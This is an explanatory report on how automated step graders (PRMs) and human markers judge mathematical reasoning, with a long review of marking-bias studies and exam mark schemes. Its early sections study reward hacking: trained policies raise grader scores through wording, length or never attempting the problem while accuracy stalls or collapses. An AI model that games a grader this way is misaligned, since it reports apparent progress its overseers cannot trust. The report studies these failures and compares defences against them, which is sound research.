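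The sentence in the second failure contains no mistake, so it isn't fluent but wrong reasoning, and a step-level grader is correct to pass it. The failure comes from scoring a solution by its worst step, because a solution that never attempts the problem has no bad steps. Giving no reward to solutions without a final answer would prevent this particular failure.

### How much of the gain was wording?

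To find out what the Skywork policy had learned, Tiwari and colleagues reworded its solutions to problems from the 2025 AIME without changing the mathematics. The average scores were:

- 0.246 for solutions by the untrained policy
- 0.641 for solutions by the trained policy
- 0.472 for the trained policy's solutions after rewording

Training raised the score by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 of that, or 43%. Tiwari and colleagues attribute that 43% to style and the rest to content.

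The drop is much larger than in their editing experiment, where rewording ordinary solutions lowered the score by only 0.02 on average under the 7B Skywork PRM. Wording can matter much more after training, because training pushes the model toward whatever wording the grader scores highly.

The exact share due to style is less certain, because Tiwari and colleagues didn't report scores for reworded solutions by the untrained policy. Some of the drop may therefore come from rewording itself. If rewording lowers any solution's score by 0.02, the share due to style falls from 43% to 38%. The other 57% may not come from better reasoning, since accuracy on the training problems hardly changed. It could come partly from longer solutions or a more orderly layout, which rewording can leave intact.

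The experiment was also an extreme case because the policy could solve almost none of the problems, so the grader had hardly any correct solutions to reward. Tiwari and colleagues report no comparison run with final-answer rewards. Such a run might have failed too, since GRPO learns nothing from a group of solutions that all get zero. The runs show that scores can rise sharply without any gain in accuracy, but not how often this happens when the policy is capable of solving the problems.

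Zhang, Shan and colleagues trained a more capable policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on about 57,000 problems with an ordinary PRM as the only reward. Its score again climbed quickly while its accuracy on MATH-500 collapsed, and its solutions became long and repetitive. This is some evidence that the divergence between score and accuracy is not limited to tiny policies on problems they can't solve.

### Does a better grader train a better policy?

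Agrawal and colleagues also used PRISM to train a 1.5B Qwen2.5 policy and compared it with one trained on Qwen-PRM-7B's scores. The last column of the table shows a policy rewarded only for correct final answers, taken from *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026). The PRM-only run in *VeriGate* has exactly the same six results as the Qwen-PRM-7B column, so it is probably the same run.

| Test | Trained on Qwen-PRM-7B | Trained on PRISM | Trained on final answers |
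|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 31.2% | 42.5% | 71.1% |
| MATH-500 | 14.2% | 15.8% | 39.8% |
| AMC | 3.6% | 9.6% | 15.1% |
| Minerva | 6.3% | 5.9% | 7.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 5.0% | 4.0% | 15.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

PRISM did better than Qwen-PRM-7B on three tests and worse on two, but some of the differences are tiny. The percentages fit a Minerva test of 272 problems and an AMC test of 83, so the drop on Minerva would be one problem and the gain on AMC would be five.

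Neither paper gives the untrained policy's accuracy, so the table can't show whether PRISM improved the policy. Indirect evidence suggests it didn't. Agrawal, Liu and Huang also ran final-answer training on only the hardest problems, where nearly every reward is zero and the policy has little to learn from. Those policies still scored 49% and 61% on GSM8K, above PRISM's 42.5%. Most likely, both PRMs made the policy worse, but PRISM lowered its accuracy by less.

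Even PRISM's 11-point lead on GSM8K may be partly due to chance. When Agrawal, Liu and Huang trained the same policy on Qwen-PRM-7B's scores using only 2,969 hard MATH problems, it scored 64.5% on GSM8K, more than twice the 31.2% it scored after training on the full set. Because results vary this much between set-ups, one run per grader isn't enough to measure the effect of a lower false-positive rate.

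The collapse didn't occur with a 7B policy. It scored 92.0% on GSM8K after PRM-only training and 92.3% after final-answer training. The training method may explain this as much as the stronger model does, since the 7B runs updated only a small set of added weights.

### Runs where step scores helped

In several 2026 experiments, step scores improved training. In most of them, the developers also rewarded right answers and limited the PRM's influence.

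Agrawal, Liu and Huang used the PRM's scores as the reward only when all eight sampled solutions to a problem were wrong. Otherwise, they based the reward on the final answers. Adding this rule to the PRM-only method raised the 1.5B policy's accuracy on GSM8K from 31.2% to 71.0%. Their full method, VeriGate, also rewards each step based on how its score compares with the average for the same problem, instead of on its absolute score. It reached 72.1% on GSM8K and 41.6% on MATH-500, slightly above final-answer training on both. Without the rule, it still scored 67.7% and 34.0%, so relative scores seem to prevent much of the damage by themselves.

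*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) added a PRM bonus to the final-answer reward. For wrong solutions, it first centred the bonus by subtracting the average PRM score of all wrong solutions to the same problem.

In one of their examples, the problem is to find the largest value of (wx + xy + yz)/(w² + x² + y² + z²) for positive numbers. The policy set all four numbers equal and got 3/4, but the correct answer is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. The assumption looks natural and the rest of the solution is orderly, so the PRM gave the solution a score of 0.736. The wrong solutions to this problem averaged 0.643, so centring reduced this solution's bonus to 0.093.

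With eight samples per problem, a 1.5B policy scored 74.9% on MATH-500 with the centred bonus, 68.4% with final answers alone and 67.8% with an uncentred bonus, so the PRM helped only after centring. Part of the gain may simply come from a larger reward for getting the answer right, because right solutions keep their full bonus under centring. Centring also doesn't remove the fault entirely, because the 3/4 solution still earns more than the average wrong one.

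A third approach is to use step scores only early in training. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent whose step rewards rose while the quality of its results fell. The agent kept gathering evidence without finishing, and 44.1% of its attempts ran out of room, compared with 0.3% under outcome rewards alone. Reducing the weight of the step rewards to zero between updates 20 and 30 fixed this. On one type of editing task, the agent then improved by 0.141 over its untrained version, compared with 0.050 under outcome rewards alone.

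Step rewards can also keep a policy from settling on one approach too soon. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), a data-analysis agent trained with step rewards kept improving after 200 training steps, when an agent trained only on outcomes had stopped.

Giving the final answer more weight isn't always better, though. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compared five reward schemes for small models on GSM8K. Step rewards alone did best, at 63.7%, and a mix of 10% step reward and 90% final-answer reward did worst.

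Many of these safeguards need an answer that software can check, which a proof doesn't have. Zhang, Shan and colleagues come closest to removing this requirement. They reward each step with log(1 − h_t), where h_t is their PRM's estimate of the chance that the solution goes wrong at that step. The reward is never above zero, so a policy can't raise its total by adding steps. A 7B policy trained only on these rewards scored 77.8% on MATH-500, compared with 76.2% for one trained on final answers. But the PRM was trained on solutions to problems with known answers, so the method still depends on checkable problems.

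## Are human markers of mathematics swayed by presentation, notation and confidence?

When software has no short answer to check, as with most written proofs, developers rely on human judgement. People also labelled the steps in PRM800K and gave the verdicts in *ProcessBench*, so any bias that human markers share can affect both how automated graders are trained and how they are tested. Experiments show that presentation, notation and the author's standing can affect human verdicts, but much of the evidence comes from essays or from readers with little mathematical training.

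### Presentation

Researchers have studied handwriting more than any other feature of presentation. In the usual experiment, they copy out the same essay in a neat hand and in a poor but readable one, then give the two versions to different markers. *It Is More Than Just the Message* (Graham, Harris and Hebert, 2011) combined the results of these experiments and similar ones on spelling, grammar and typing. The table gives the average effect in standard deviations of the marks.

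| Change to the essay | Comparisons | Effect on the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Less legible handwriting, school pupils' work | 5 | −1.03 |
| Less legible handwriting, college students' work | 4 | −0.39 |
| Spelling errors | 5 | −0.38 |
| Grammar errors | 5 | −0.56 |
| Typed instead of handwritten | 7 | −0.48 |

A drop of 1.03 standard deviations would move an average paper from the 50th percentile to about the 15th. In most of the handwriting experiments, the markers were supposed to judge only the content. But none of those experiments trained the markers, and two of the five school comparisons date from 1929. The handwriting also differed greatly between versions. In three of the experiments, the two versions scored about 25 and 90 on a 100-point legibility scale.

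In one of the school comparisons, *The effect of variations in handwriting and print on evaluation of student essays*, Klein and Taub (2005) gave 53 teachers compositions that impartial experts had all graded at 80%. A pupil with good handwriting had copied out two of the four compositions, and a pupil with poor handwriting the other two. The teachers graded the compositions in poor handwriting 1.10 standard deviations lower. Because the two pupils copied different compositions, some of the gap could reflect differences between the texts that the experts had missed. Klein and Taub also varied the writing tool and the use of colour and underlining. They concluded that the teachers counted only the features they thought it fair to count, so part of the handwriting effect may be a deliberate penalty.

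*Towards a better understanding of the legibility bias in performance assessments* (Greifeneder, Zelt and colleagues, 2012) controlled the comparison more tightly. In a pre-test and two experiments with 132 German university students, some readers saw each essay in neat handwriting and others saw it in poor handwriting. The groups switched between essays, so none saw only neat work. Neat handwriting raised the ratings in both experiments, and readers' guesses about the writer's gender did not explain the effect.

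Greifeneder and colleagues attribute the effect to fluency. *Processing Fluency in Education* (Reber and Greifeneder, 2017) explains that neat writing is easier to read, the ease feels pleasant, and the reader mistakes this feeling for a sign of good content. The paper also cites findings on belief, including an experiment in which people were more likely to judge a statement true when its text stood out clearly from the background. This experiment is the closest human parallel to a grader that passes a false step because it reads well.

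Markers can partly correct for this bias. Reber and Greifeneder report that markers graded with less bias when they learned that ease of reading might influence them. Telling people to ignore a feature has worked less well in other tasks, and people who try to correct a bias often correct too much or too little. Making the text harder to read isn't a reliable remedy either. A 2007 experiment found that a hard-to-read font helped people avoid tempting wrong answers, but later attempts to repeat it failed or succeeded only with selected groups.

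Typed essays received lower marks than handwritten ones in all seven comparisons, even though typed text is easier to read. The markers had training in six of those comparisons. Graham and colleagues cite an earlier study in which markers said they expected more polish from typed work and gave handwritten work more benefit of the doubt. Expectations about the writer can therefore outweigh ease of reading.

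### Presentation of mathematics

All of these experiments used essays, and a mathematics marker can rely on more than a general impression of quality. But the suspicion that appearance matters in mathematics is old. According to Meadows and Billington's 2005 review of research on marking, Starch and Elliott had teachers mark the same examination scripts in 1912 and 1913. Starch and Elliott expected more agreement in mathematics than in English and found less. They suggested that some teachers had taken the script's poor appearance into account while others had ignored it. But the teachers also came from schools with different standards, which could have produced the same spread of marks.

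Markers of modern examinations disagree much less than those Starch and Elliott described. *The reliability of marking of general certificate of secondary education scripts*, a study of English school examinations taken in 1994, found extremely high reliability in mathematics and notably lower reliability in English. High reliability doesn't rule out a bias that all the markers share, since markers who all deduct a point for untidy work still agree with each other.

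Experience and clear marking rules seem to protect examiners from handwriting bias. *Could handwriting bias write off exam chances?* (Christodoulou, 2018) reports that Meadows and Billington found many studies that showed this bias, but also more modern studies of formal examinations that did not. They concluded that, on balance, experienced examiners are not susceptible. QCA, the body that then oversaw national curriculum tests in England, relied on a similar 1998 review by Baird and planned no further research on handwriting.

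There is some direct evidence of mathematicians objecting to how an argument is laid out. In Weber's *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, eight mathematicians judged a short proof that if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n. The proof supposes that n is not a multiple of 3, introduces the numbers 3k + 1 and 3k + 2, and shows that neither has a square divisible by 3. Seven accepted it, and the eighth rejected it because the first three lines were awkward.

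In Inglis and Alcock's *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, twelve other mathematicians judged the same proof, and five rejected it. One complained that the proof had most of the right ingredients but not in the right order. The complaint is partly justified, because the proof lacks an explicit statement that n must equal 3k + 1 or 3k + 2, though a reader can easily supply it. In the terms used for automated graders, these rejections look like false negatives, since poor presentation led mathematicians to reject a sound argument.

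### Notation

Mathematical notation can make work seem better to people who can't evaluate it. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, recruited 200 American adults online who had postgraduate degrees and experience of reading research reports. Each read the summaries of two published papers, one on food sharing among foragers and one on how a criminal record affects job applications. Eriksson added a sentence to one of the two, chosen at random. It described a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with an equation adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Sequential effects and the equation's symbols had nothing to do with the rest of either summary.

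The participants rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. The table shows how much higher they rated the summary with the equation than the one without it.

| Field of degree | Participants | Advantage of the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
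| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The overall advantage is modest, at about a fifth of a standard deviation. The figure for education and other degrees is much larger, but it comes from only 31 people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 22 points. For mathematics, science and technology, the interval runs from about −6 to 3, so a small positive effect is still possible. The most experienced readers, who had read over 100 research reports, were swayed at least as much as those who had read 10 to 100.

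Eriksson suggests that people without mathematical training are in awe of mathematics they can't evaluate, but notes that the groups may differ in other ways. Another possible explanation is that some participants were rewarding what seemed to be an extra result, because the added sentence claims that the researchers developed a model. Adding the same claim without the equation would have separated the two explanations. The participants were also rating research from a summary, a much vaguer task than checking whether one line of algebra follows from another.

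Studies of school and college mathematics come closer to that task. Inglis and Alcock describe a survey by Healy and Hoyles (2000), in which school pupils expected algebraic arguments to earn the best mark from their teacher, even when the algebra was nonsense. The survey shows what pupils believed about their teachers, who might not have given those marks.

Weber recounts that Martin and Harel (1989) found that people training to teach in elementary schools would accept flawed arguments in the traditional two-column layout, with statements on one side and reasons on the other, and reject valid proofs written as paragraphs. The layout therefore caused errors in both directions, as one would expect if the trainees were recognizing the form of a proof instead of checking its content.

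Symbols often make mathematics harder to read, so ease of reading can't explain these results. Inglis and Alcock cite a study by Österholm (2005) in which undergraduates understood an introduction to group theory better when it used only words than when it mixed words and symbols. Notation seems to impress readers because it looks like what a competent mathematician would write. It adds to plausibility, in the sense used for automated graders, and may do so even when it reduces fluency.

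### Where students and mathematicians look

Inglis and Alcock tested whether weaker readers focus on notation and neglect logic. They had 18 first-year mathematics undergraduates and 12 research mathematicians, all from one English university, read six short arguments on a screen while hidden cameras recorded where they looked. Participants judged each argument valid or invalid, with no time limit.

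| Argument | Clear mistake? | Mathematicians who accepted it (of 12) | Students who accepted it (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | no | 7 | 11 |
| 3 | debatable | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | yes | 0 | 11 |
| 5 | debatable | 6 | 11 |
| 6 | yes | 0 | 8 |

The students wrongly approved the three arguments with clear mistakes in 28 of 54 judgments, a false-positive rate of 52% for whole solutions. The mathematicians approved them in none of 36. The students accepted argument 2, the proof with the awkward opening, only slightly more often (61%), so they could barely tell it apart from the flawed arguments.

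Argument 4 is circular because it is meant to prove that n is a multiple of 3, but its second line already states that n = 3m. The algebra that follows is tidy, and 11 of the 18 students accepted the argument.

Argument 6 is a supposed proof that there are infinitely many primes of the form 4k + 1, and it contains a plausible error expressed in words. The proof assumes that there are finitely many such primes and adds 4 to their product, which gives another number of the form 4k + 1. The error is the next claim, that every number of this form is divisible by a prime of the same form. The number 9 is a counterexample, because it has this form but its only prime factor is 3. The rest of the argument is logically sound, and someone who checked only the formulae would find nothing wrong.

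The students spent 55% of their reading time on formulae, compared with 45% for the mathematicians. Both groups spent about six minutes in total on the formulae across the six arguments. The percentages differ because the mathematicians spent longer on the words, which carry most of the logical connections.

Mathematicians also moved their eyes between lines about 50% more often than students, mainly between one line and the next. For argument 6, Inglis and Alcock counted how often a reader looked at a line, went back to the line before it and then returned, as one might when checking whether a line follows from the previous one. They compared places where a line needs a justification with places where it doesn't, such as a line that only introduces a definition. Mathematicians made 14.9 more of these return trips where a justification was needed than where it wasn't, while students made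 5.0 more.

The students looked for missing justifications, but less than the mathematicians did. The experiment can't show that looking at formulae caused the wrong approvals. The students might have spent less time on the connections because they lacked the knowledge to judge them. Their pauses on formulae were also longer, averaging 433 milliseconds against the mathematicians' 343, which suggests that they found the notation harder to process. Changing the amount of notation while keeping the argument the same would test more directly whether formulae cause wrong approvals.

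### Authority and confidence

A marker may also trust an argument because of who wrote it. Davies, Miller and Infante (2021), in *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, interviewed nine research mathematicians at a university in the eastern United States. The interviews used abbreviated proofs of three propositions, one of which was that some run of 100 consecutive whole numbers contains no primes. These proofs left out details, such as the definition of a new variable, but every mathematician could follow them.

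The interviewers first told the mathematicians that a colleague had presented the proofs in a lecture, and asked whether the proofs were correct and suitable for teaching. They then showed the same proofs again, said a student had written them, and asked for a mark out of ten. Most of the mathematicians accepted the colleague's proofs and were more critical of the student's. One said she began reading the colleague's work assuming it was correct.

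The abbreviated proofs contained no false steps, so the study doesn't show that authority gets false steps approved. The colleague's version also always came first, so the mathematicians may have noticed more gaps simply because they were reading the proof a second time. Some also had good reasons for using different standards. A lecturer may leave a gap for students to think about, while a student has to show that they can fill it.

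Weber's interviews suggest that an author's standing can affect how carefully mathematicians check a proof. Six of his eight participants said they would not check a mathematician's proof the same way as a student's. Four were more inclined to assume that a doubtful claim was wrong if a student had made it. One said he usually dismissed anything strange in a student's proof as nonsense, but would look deeper if a colleague had written it. Another said that in a field he didn't know at all, he would probably just believe a published proof. Authority could let an error through in these cases, but Weber was asking the mathematicians what they thought they would do, and such reports may be inaccurate. One mathematician told Inglis and Alcock that she normally scanned a whole proof before reading it line by line, but her recorded eye movements didn't match this.

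Davies and colleagues changed the supposed author and left the text alone, so their results can't show whether confident wording sways markers, for example whether they are more likely to pass a false step introduced by "clearly" than one introduced by "I think". In a loosely comparable experiment on speech, described by Reber and Greifeneder, listeners found statements less credible when the speaker had a foreign accent, although the speakers were only reading aloud statements supplied by the experimenter, so the accent carried no information about truth. But an accent makes speech harder to understand without making it less assertive, so the result is more evidence of an effect of fluency than of confidence.

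### How far does expertise protect?

Knowledge of the subject seems to help more than general experience. On average, the participants with degrees in mathematics, science or technology gave the meaningless equation no credit, while having read many research reports made no difference. But Weber cites interviews by Knuth (2002) in which many of the 16 well-qualified high school mathematics teachers were prepared to accept flawed arguments as proofs. Questioning can partly make up for a lack of expertise. Eight undergraduates in a study by Selden and Selden (2003) did no better than chance at first, but improved as the interviewers' questions made them reconsider the arguments.

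Even experts don't derive every step. Weber recorded 225 cases of mathematicians reading a claim that needed checking. They accepted 122 of the claims immediately, rejected 20 and couldn't decide on 6. They were unsure about the other 77 at first, then found a reason to accept each one. Only 15 of those reasons amounted to a small proof, while 33 were informal arguments and 19 relied on examples.

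In six of the 19, the mathematician looked for a counterexample and accepted the claim after failing to find one. In two, the mathematician accepted the claim after checking a single example. One mathematician accepted a claim about 3ᵃ + 1 for every even number a after checking only that 3² + 1 is 10. The claim was true, and he may have known from number theory that one example would do. Still, these experts sometimes approved a step because they found nothing wrong with it. Many automated graders let plausible errors through in the same way.

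Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, found that 109 research mathematicians disagreed substantially over whether to accept a purported proof in undergraduate calculus. Applied mathematicians were more likely to accept it than pure mathematicians. Those who rejected it were more confident in their verdict than those who accepted it. Those who accepted it usually kept to their verdict after being shown an objection that other mathematicians had raised.

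If the mathematicians had just overlooked a mistake, most should have changed their minds once someone pointed it out. Inglis and colleagues therefore conclude that mathematicians do not share a single standard of validity. Giaquinto (2016), in *Mathematical proof*, disputes this, arguing that the data don't rule out an objective standard.

Weber's interviews support a less sweeping explanation, at least for one argument, which goes straight from n · n = 3x to the conclusion that 3 divides n. All eight mathematicians saw that the step could be justified by a standard theorem, that a prime which divides a product must divide one of its factors. Five still rejected the argument, two accepted it and one declined to judge. They were unsure whether the student was allowed to use the theorem at that point in the course. Mathematicians with the same idea of validity could give different verdicts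 because they made different assumptions about what the class had already proved.

Argument 5 in the eye-tracking study, which derives the integral of 1/x from a limit, raises a similar question. The 12 mathematicians split six to six on it. Two were concerned about its assumptions, such as how it defined the exponential function, but both thought it probably worked. Agreement on cases like these might improve if the instructions specified what a solver may assume.

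Mathematicians also disagree much less about ordinary proofs. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. The mathematicians disagreed about one that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer, but they considered both unusual and knew that colleagues might judge them differently. There was a strong consensus that the typical proofs, which used standard methods, were valid. This fits the eye-tracking study, in which every participant rejected the three clearly flawed arguments, and suggests that expert labels are dependable when an error is clear and the assumptions are known. The five rejections of argument 2 show that mathematicians can still disagree about a simple proof when it is badly written.

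Research on experts has mostly used short, elementary arguments, so it can't show how often mathematicians miss subtle errors in long ones. The experts in *ProcessBench* often disagreed at first about wrong solutions to Olympiad-level problems, partly because they had to name the exact step where a solution went wrong rather than judge the whole solution.

### How closely do PRMs resemble human markers?

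PRMs most resemble people who know what a proof looks like but are poor at checking one. Both often accept circular arguments. Eleven of the 18 students (61%) accepted argument 4, and Qwen-PRM-7B passes 84% of the circular steps in *PRMBench*, although the two tests are too different for a close comparison. Both can also depend on form. The trainee teachers looked for a two-column layout, and most of the reasoning features that Dontsov and colleagues identified inside a PRM responded to formatting.

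A PRM that misses an omitted condition makes the same kind of mistake as a student who checks the algebra but neglects the link between two lines. The causes may differ, because eye movements show that students spent less time on the links, whereas a PRM processes every word of the solution and may still not use the information.

The handwriting effect has no direct counterpart in a PRM that receives typed text. The nearest equivalent is wording. In experiments by Tiwari and colleagues, rewording ordinary solutions changed PRM scores very little, while in the essay experiments, handwriting changed marks by up to one standard deviation. The essay experiments measured the marks that work received, not whether markers accepted false statements in it. A marker could deduct marks for untidiness and still catch every error, so the legibility effect can't be converted into a false-positive rate.

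People can also respond to a warning about bias, as the markers did when they learned about the effect of easy reading. A PRM that takes only a problem and its steps as input cannot be given such a warning, so developers usually have to change its training data, its loss or how they use its scores.

A weak bias may matter more in a PRM than in a person, because developers use PRMs to train policies. A policy in training can try thousands of solutions on the same grader and repeat whatever scores well, whereas a pupil gets only a few marks a week from a teacher and learns slowly what that teacher likes. This may help explain why, in experiments by Tiwari and colleagues, rewording lowered solutions' scores much more once a policy had trained on a PRM's scores.

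## Why do markers credit reasoning that is not on the page, and which marking schemes stop it?

A marker can also pass faulty work when a solution skips steps. The marker may fill in the missing reasoning and credit the writer for it, even if the writer's own unwritten reasoning was wrong.

### Two physics solutions with the same answer

In *Grading student problem solutions*, Henderson, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2004) asked 30 physics instructors in Minnesota to mark students' solutions out of 10. In the problem, someone whirls a stone weighing 18 N in a vertical circle of radius 65 cm and lets go when it is moving straight up. The stone has to reach 23 m above the lowest point of the circle. The student must find the force on the string when the stone passes the lowest point. The correct answer is 1,292 N.

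Two of the solutions had the right answer. One explained its reasoning and contained two mistakes that cancelled out. The other was brief, with a few equations and no explanation. Its equations also appeared in the explained solution, with at most trivial changes, so the student who wrote the brief one could have made the same mistakes. The interviewers told instructors about the mistakes in the explained solution, so the marks didn't depend on whether an instructor spotted them.

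The equation v² = 2gh in the brief solution can hide mistakes. It is correct if v is the stone's speed at the lowest point and h is 23 m. But a student might take v to be the speed at release and still use 23 m, forgetting that the stone is already 65 cm up by then and h should be 22.35 m. If the student also forgets that the stone slows down between the lowest point and the release, the two mistakes cancel, and the student writes the same equation and gets the same force, 1,292 N, as someone who reasoned correctly.

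Thirteen instructors marked the brief solution higher, twelve marked the explained solution higher, and five gave both the same mark. Yet almost all the instructors said they told students to show their reasoning.

### Who has to prove what

Henderson and colleagues analysed in detail the interviews with six instructors from a research university. Five of the six wanted to see reasoning to tell whether a student understood. All six were reluctant to take marks off a solution that might be right, and five tended to assume the student had been thinking correctly.

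These motives can conflict within one person. *Instructor's Ideas about Problem Solving* (Kuo, Heller and colleagues, 2001), an early presentation of the same research, quotes an instructor who complained that not a single word showed the student hadn't guessed, but who also said that the student "had to know the 3 principles involved in the problem perfectly".

Henderson and colleagues explain the marks by who bears the burden of proof. Instructors who place it on themselves take marks off only when they see explicit evidence of a mistake, while those who place it on the student give marks only for explicit evidence of correct knowledge and procedure.

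| Instructor | Explained solution | Brief solution | Who bore the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 4 | Student |
| 2 | 9.5 | 10 | Instructor |
| 3 | 6.8 | 9.2 | Instructor |
| 4 | 10 | 7 | Instructor |
| 5 | 7.5 | 10 | Instructor |
| 6 | 9 | 9 | Instructor |

Instructor 5 gave the brief solution full marks because nothing in it was wrong. Instructors 3, 4 and 6 believed the student understood the physics but took marks off because they required students to show their reasoning. Only instructor 1 withheld marks because the student hadn't shown any understanding.

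Giving the benefit of the doubt can be a reasonable way to estimate what a student knows. If 80% of the students who write the brief solution reasoned correctly and deserve 10, while the other 20% made the cancelling mistakes and deserve 7.5, the average deserved mark is 9.5, so a mark well above 7.5 is a sensible guess. But a step-level grader has to decide whether the written steps establish the answer, and a few unexplained equations don't. A policy trained on marks like instructor 5's would benefit from leaving out any reasoning that might contain a mistake.

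Markers in other subjects also fill gaps in students' answers. Herridge, Tashiro and Talanquer (2021) watched 29 chemistry instructors mark exam answers. Some judged only what the student had written, while others inferred what the student understood. Among experienced instructors, this difference was linked to the grades they gave. Eleven of the 29 said they tried to find something to give points for. One gave a point for the single sentence that resonance makes a molecule more stable, while remarking that the student's professor had probably said it in class.

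Mathematicians also disagree about how much a flaw matters. In *Mathematics Professors’ Evaluation of Students’ Proofs*, Moore (2016) had four professors score seven student proofs out of 10. The professors' scores differed by 3 points or more on at least four of the proofs. Presentation probably explains little of this, because all four gave little weight to notation, layout and grammar.

*When Mathematicians Grade Proofs, Why Don't They Agree?* (Moore, 2014) attributes the differences to the markers' own errors, their general attitude to grading, the context, and their judgements of how serious a student's error was and how well the student understood. Judging a student's understanding means guessing at thoughts that aren't in the proof, so two professors can interpret the same gap differently. The study included only four professors, so it can't show how common such large differences are.

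### How examiners look for marks

Examiners in large public exams have less freedom than professors because they follow a detailed mark scheme. In *A cognitive psychological exploration of the GCSE marking process*, Suto and Greatorex (2006) asked six mathematics examiners and six business studies examiners to think aloud while marking GCSE papers, which pupils in England and Wales take at about 16. The examiners used five marking strategies.

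| Strategy | What the examiner does | Does it test validity? |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | Compares a short answer with the one in the mark scheme | No |
| Scanning | Searches the working for a particular detail, such as a number or a calculation | Not if the examiner can recognize the detail by sight |
| Evaluating | Considers whether what the candidate wrote is true and what it means | Yes |
| Scrutinising | Looks for errors and tries to reconstruct the candidate's reasoning | Yes, but the examiner may fill in gaps |
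| No response | Confirms that the candidate wrote nothing | There is nothing to test |

A marker who is matching or doing simple scanning may give credit for an expression that looks right. One mathematics examiner described staring at the page until the number 4.68 appeared, and being pleased to see it.

Examiners scrutinise a response when it is wrong, unexpected or unlike anything in the mark scheme. A plausible error looks like the step they expect, so they are unlikely to make the check that would expose it. In the solution of √(x + 2) = x, an examiner who scans for "x = 2 or x = −1" will find it in line 4 and may not think about the false claim in line 5.

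Some of the examiners interviewed worried that colleagues moved from careful thought to quick recognition before they were ready. The study was small, though, and thinking aloud may change how people mark.

The quick strategies also seem to be the most accurate. In *The 'Marking Expertise' projects*, Suto and Nadas (2007) found that examiners marked questions more accurately when they needed only matching or simple scanning. Accuracy here means closeness to the marks of the Principal Examiner, who leads the marking. Two people looking for the same number will usually both find it, whether or not the reasoning behind it is valid. The mathematics markers' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

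### Right answers with wrong or missing working

Two examination boards explicitly require clear evidence of wrong working before an examiner withholds marks for a right answer. Under Pearson Edexcel's *Mark Scheme (Results)* (2025) for a GCSE mathematics paper, a right answer scores 0 if the working makes clear that it came from a mistake. Under AQA's *GCSE Mathematics 8300/2F Foundation Tier Paper 2 Calculator Mark scheme* (2024), examiners penalize the student only when there is no doubt that the working was wrong, and must otherwise give the student the benefit of the doubt.

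In an International GCSE mark scheme, a right answer with no working normally earns full marks (Pearson, 2025). Combined with the scheme's rule about wrong working, this can reward candidates for leaving out bad reasoning. A candidate who simplifies 16/64 by writing "cancel the sixes" should get nothing for the answer 1/4, but one who does the same mentally and writes only "1/4" would normally get full marks.

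Most of these papers use points schemes. Examiners give method marks for a correct method, accuracy marks for a correct result that follows from it, and independent marks for answers that need no method. But AQA allows a correct answer to imply the method. In a question about completing a pictogram, a candidate who draws the right two circles with no working gets all three marks, including two for method. In a Pearson Edexcel question about a pile of coins, a candidate who writes only the total, "9.60", gets both method marks.

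This is reasonable for simple sums, where a wrong method rarely gives the right answer, but riskier when a common mistake also gives the right answer, as in the stone problem.

The boards make exceptions for some questions. Pearson Edexcel gives no marks for the bare answer "12" to a question about a 12-sided polygon, because candidates must show how they found it. In an AQA question on right-angled triangles, any false statement limits the candidate to one of the two marks. The example is "1.7² − 1.5² = 0.64 = 0.8", where the candidate leaves out a square root but reaches the right length. This rule would catch a wrong step that checking only the final answer would miss.

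Pearson Edexcel is strictest with follow-through marks, which reward correct work based on an earlier wrong result. If that work involves more than one stage of calculation, the examiner has to see it, even if there seems to be only one way to get the answer. Candidates with a wrong answer therefore often have to show more of their method than candidates with a right one. That makes sense for awarding partial credit, but it does little to catch errors that happen to lead to the right answer.

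### The same solution under different schemes

Suppose an exam asks for the largest solution of √(x + 2) = x and offers four marks, one each for squaring both sides, solving the quadratic, finding 2 and −1, and giving the answer 2. One candidate writes the five lines, including the false claim that −1 is a solution, and answers 2. Another writes only "2". Their totals depend on the rules for applying this scheme.

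| Rule | Five lines with the false claim | "2" with no working |
|---|---|---|
| A right answer implies a right method | 4 | 4 |
| The same, but a right answer from wrong working scores 0 | 0 or 4 | 4 |
| Candidates must show their working | 4 | 0 |
| Candidates must show their working, and the last mark depends on a check in the original equation | 3 | 0 |
| Any invalid or unsupported step fails the solution, as in a strictly marked proof | 0 | 0 |

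The mark is "0 or 4" because the examiner has to decide whether the false claim about −1 led to the answer 2. AQA's rule would give 4 if there was any doubt.

Requiring candidates to show their working stops examiners from crediting a method they have only imagined, but examiners can still accept a plausible error in that working. The last two rules catch the error in line 5. The fourth does so only because whoever wrote it expected candidates to skip the check. In real schemes, an examiner can usually award a dependent mark only after awarding an earlier one. This prevents credit for a result without its method, but an examiner who wrongly awards the first mark can then award the second.

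Follow-through marks credit correct work that builds on an earlier error. If the candidate then writes, "The solutions add up to 1", a follow-through mark is useful evidence that the candidate can add. But a developer who used that mark as a step label would teach a PRM to accept the line despite its false premise.

Illinois Wesleyan University's *How Are Proofs Graded?* describes a scheme in which the marker writes out the missing reasoning and the student loses marks for it. The marker deletes wrong steps, completes the proof in as few steps as possible, and gives credit for the proportion of steps in the finished proof that the student wrote. If the question were to solve the equation, the marker might replace line 5 with a check of 2, a check of −1 and a conclusion. The student would then have written four of the seven steps and earned about 57%.

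In a levels scheme, the marker chooses the description that best fits the work, so the scheme's effect depends on what the descriptions reward. The top level of a proof rubric from UMass Lowell (2021) describes a proof that is easy to read, with reasoning that flows clearly and a style and fluency that make it simple to check. These criteria may help a careful marker, but they also encourage a hurried one to treat readability as a sign of correctness.

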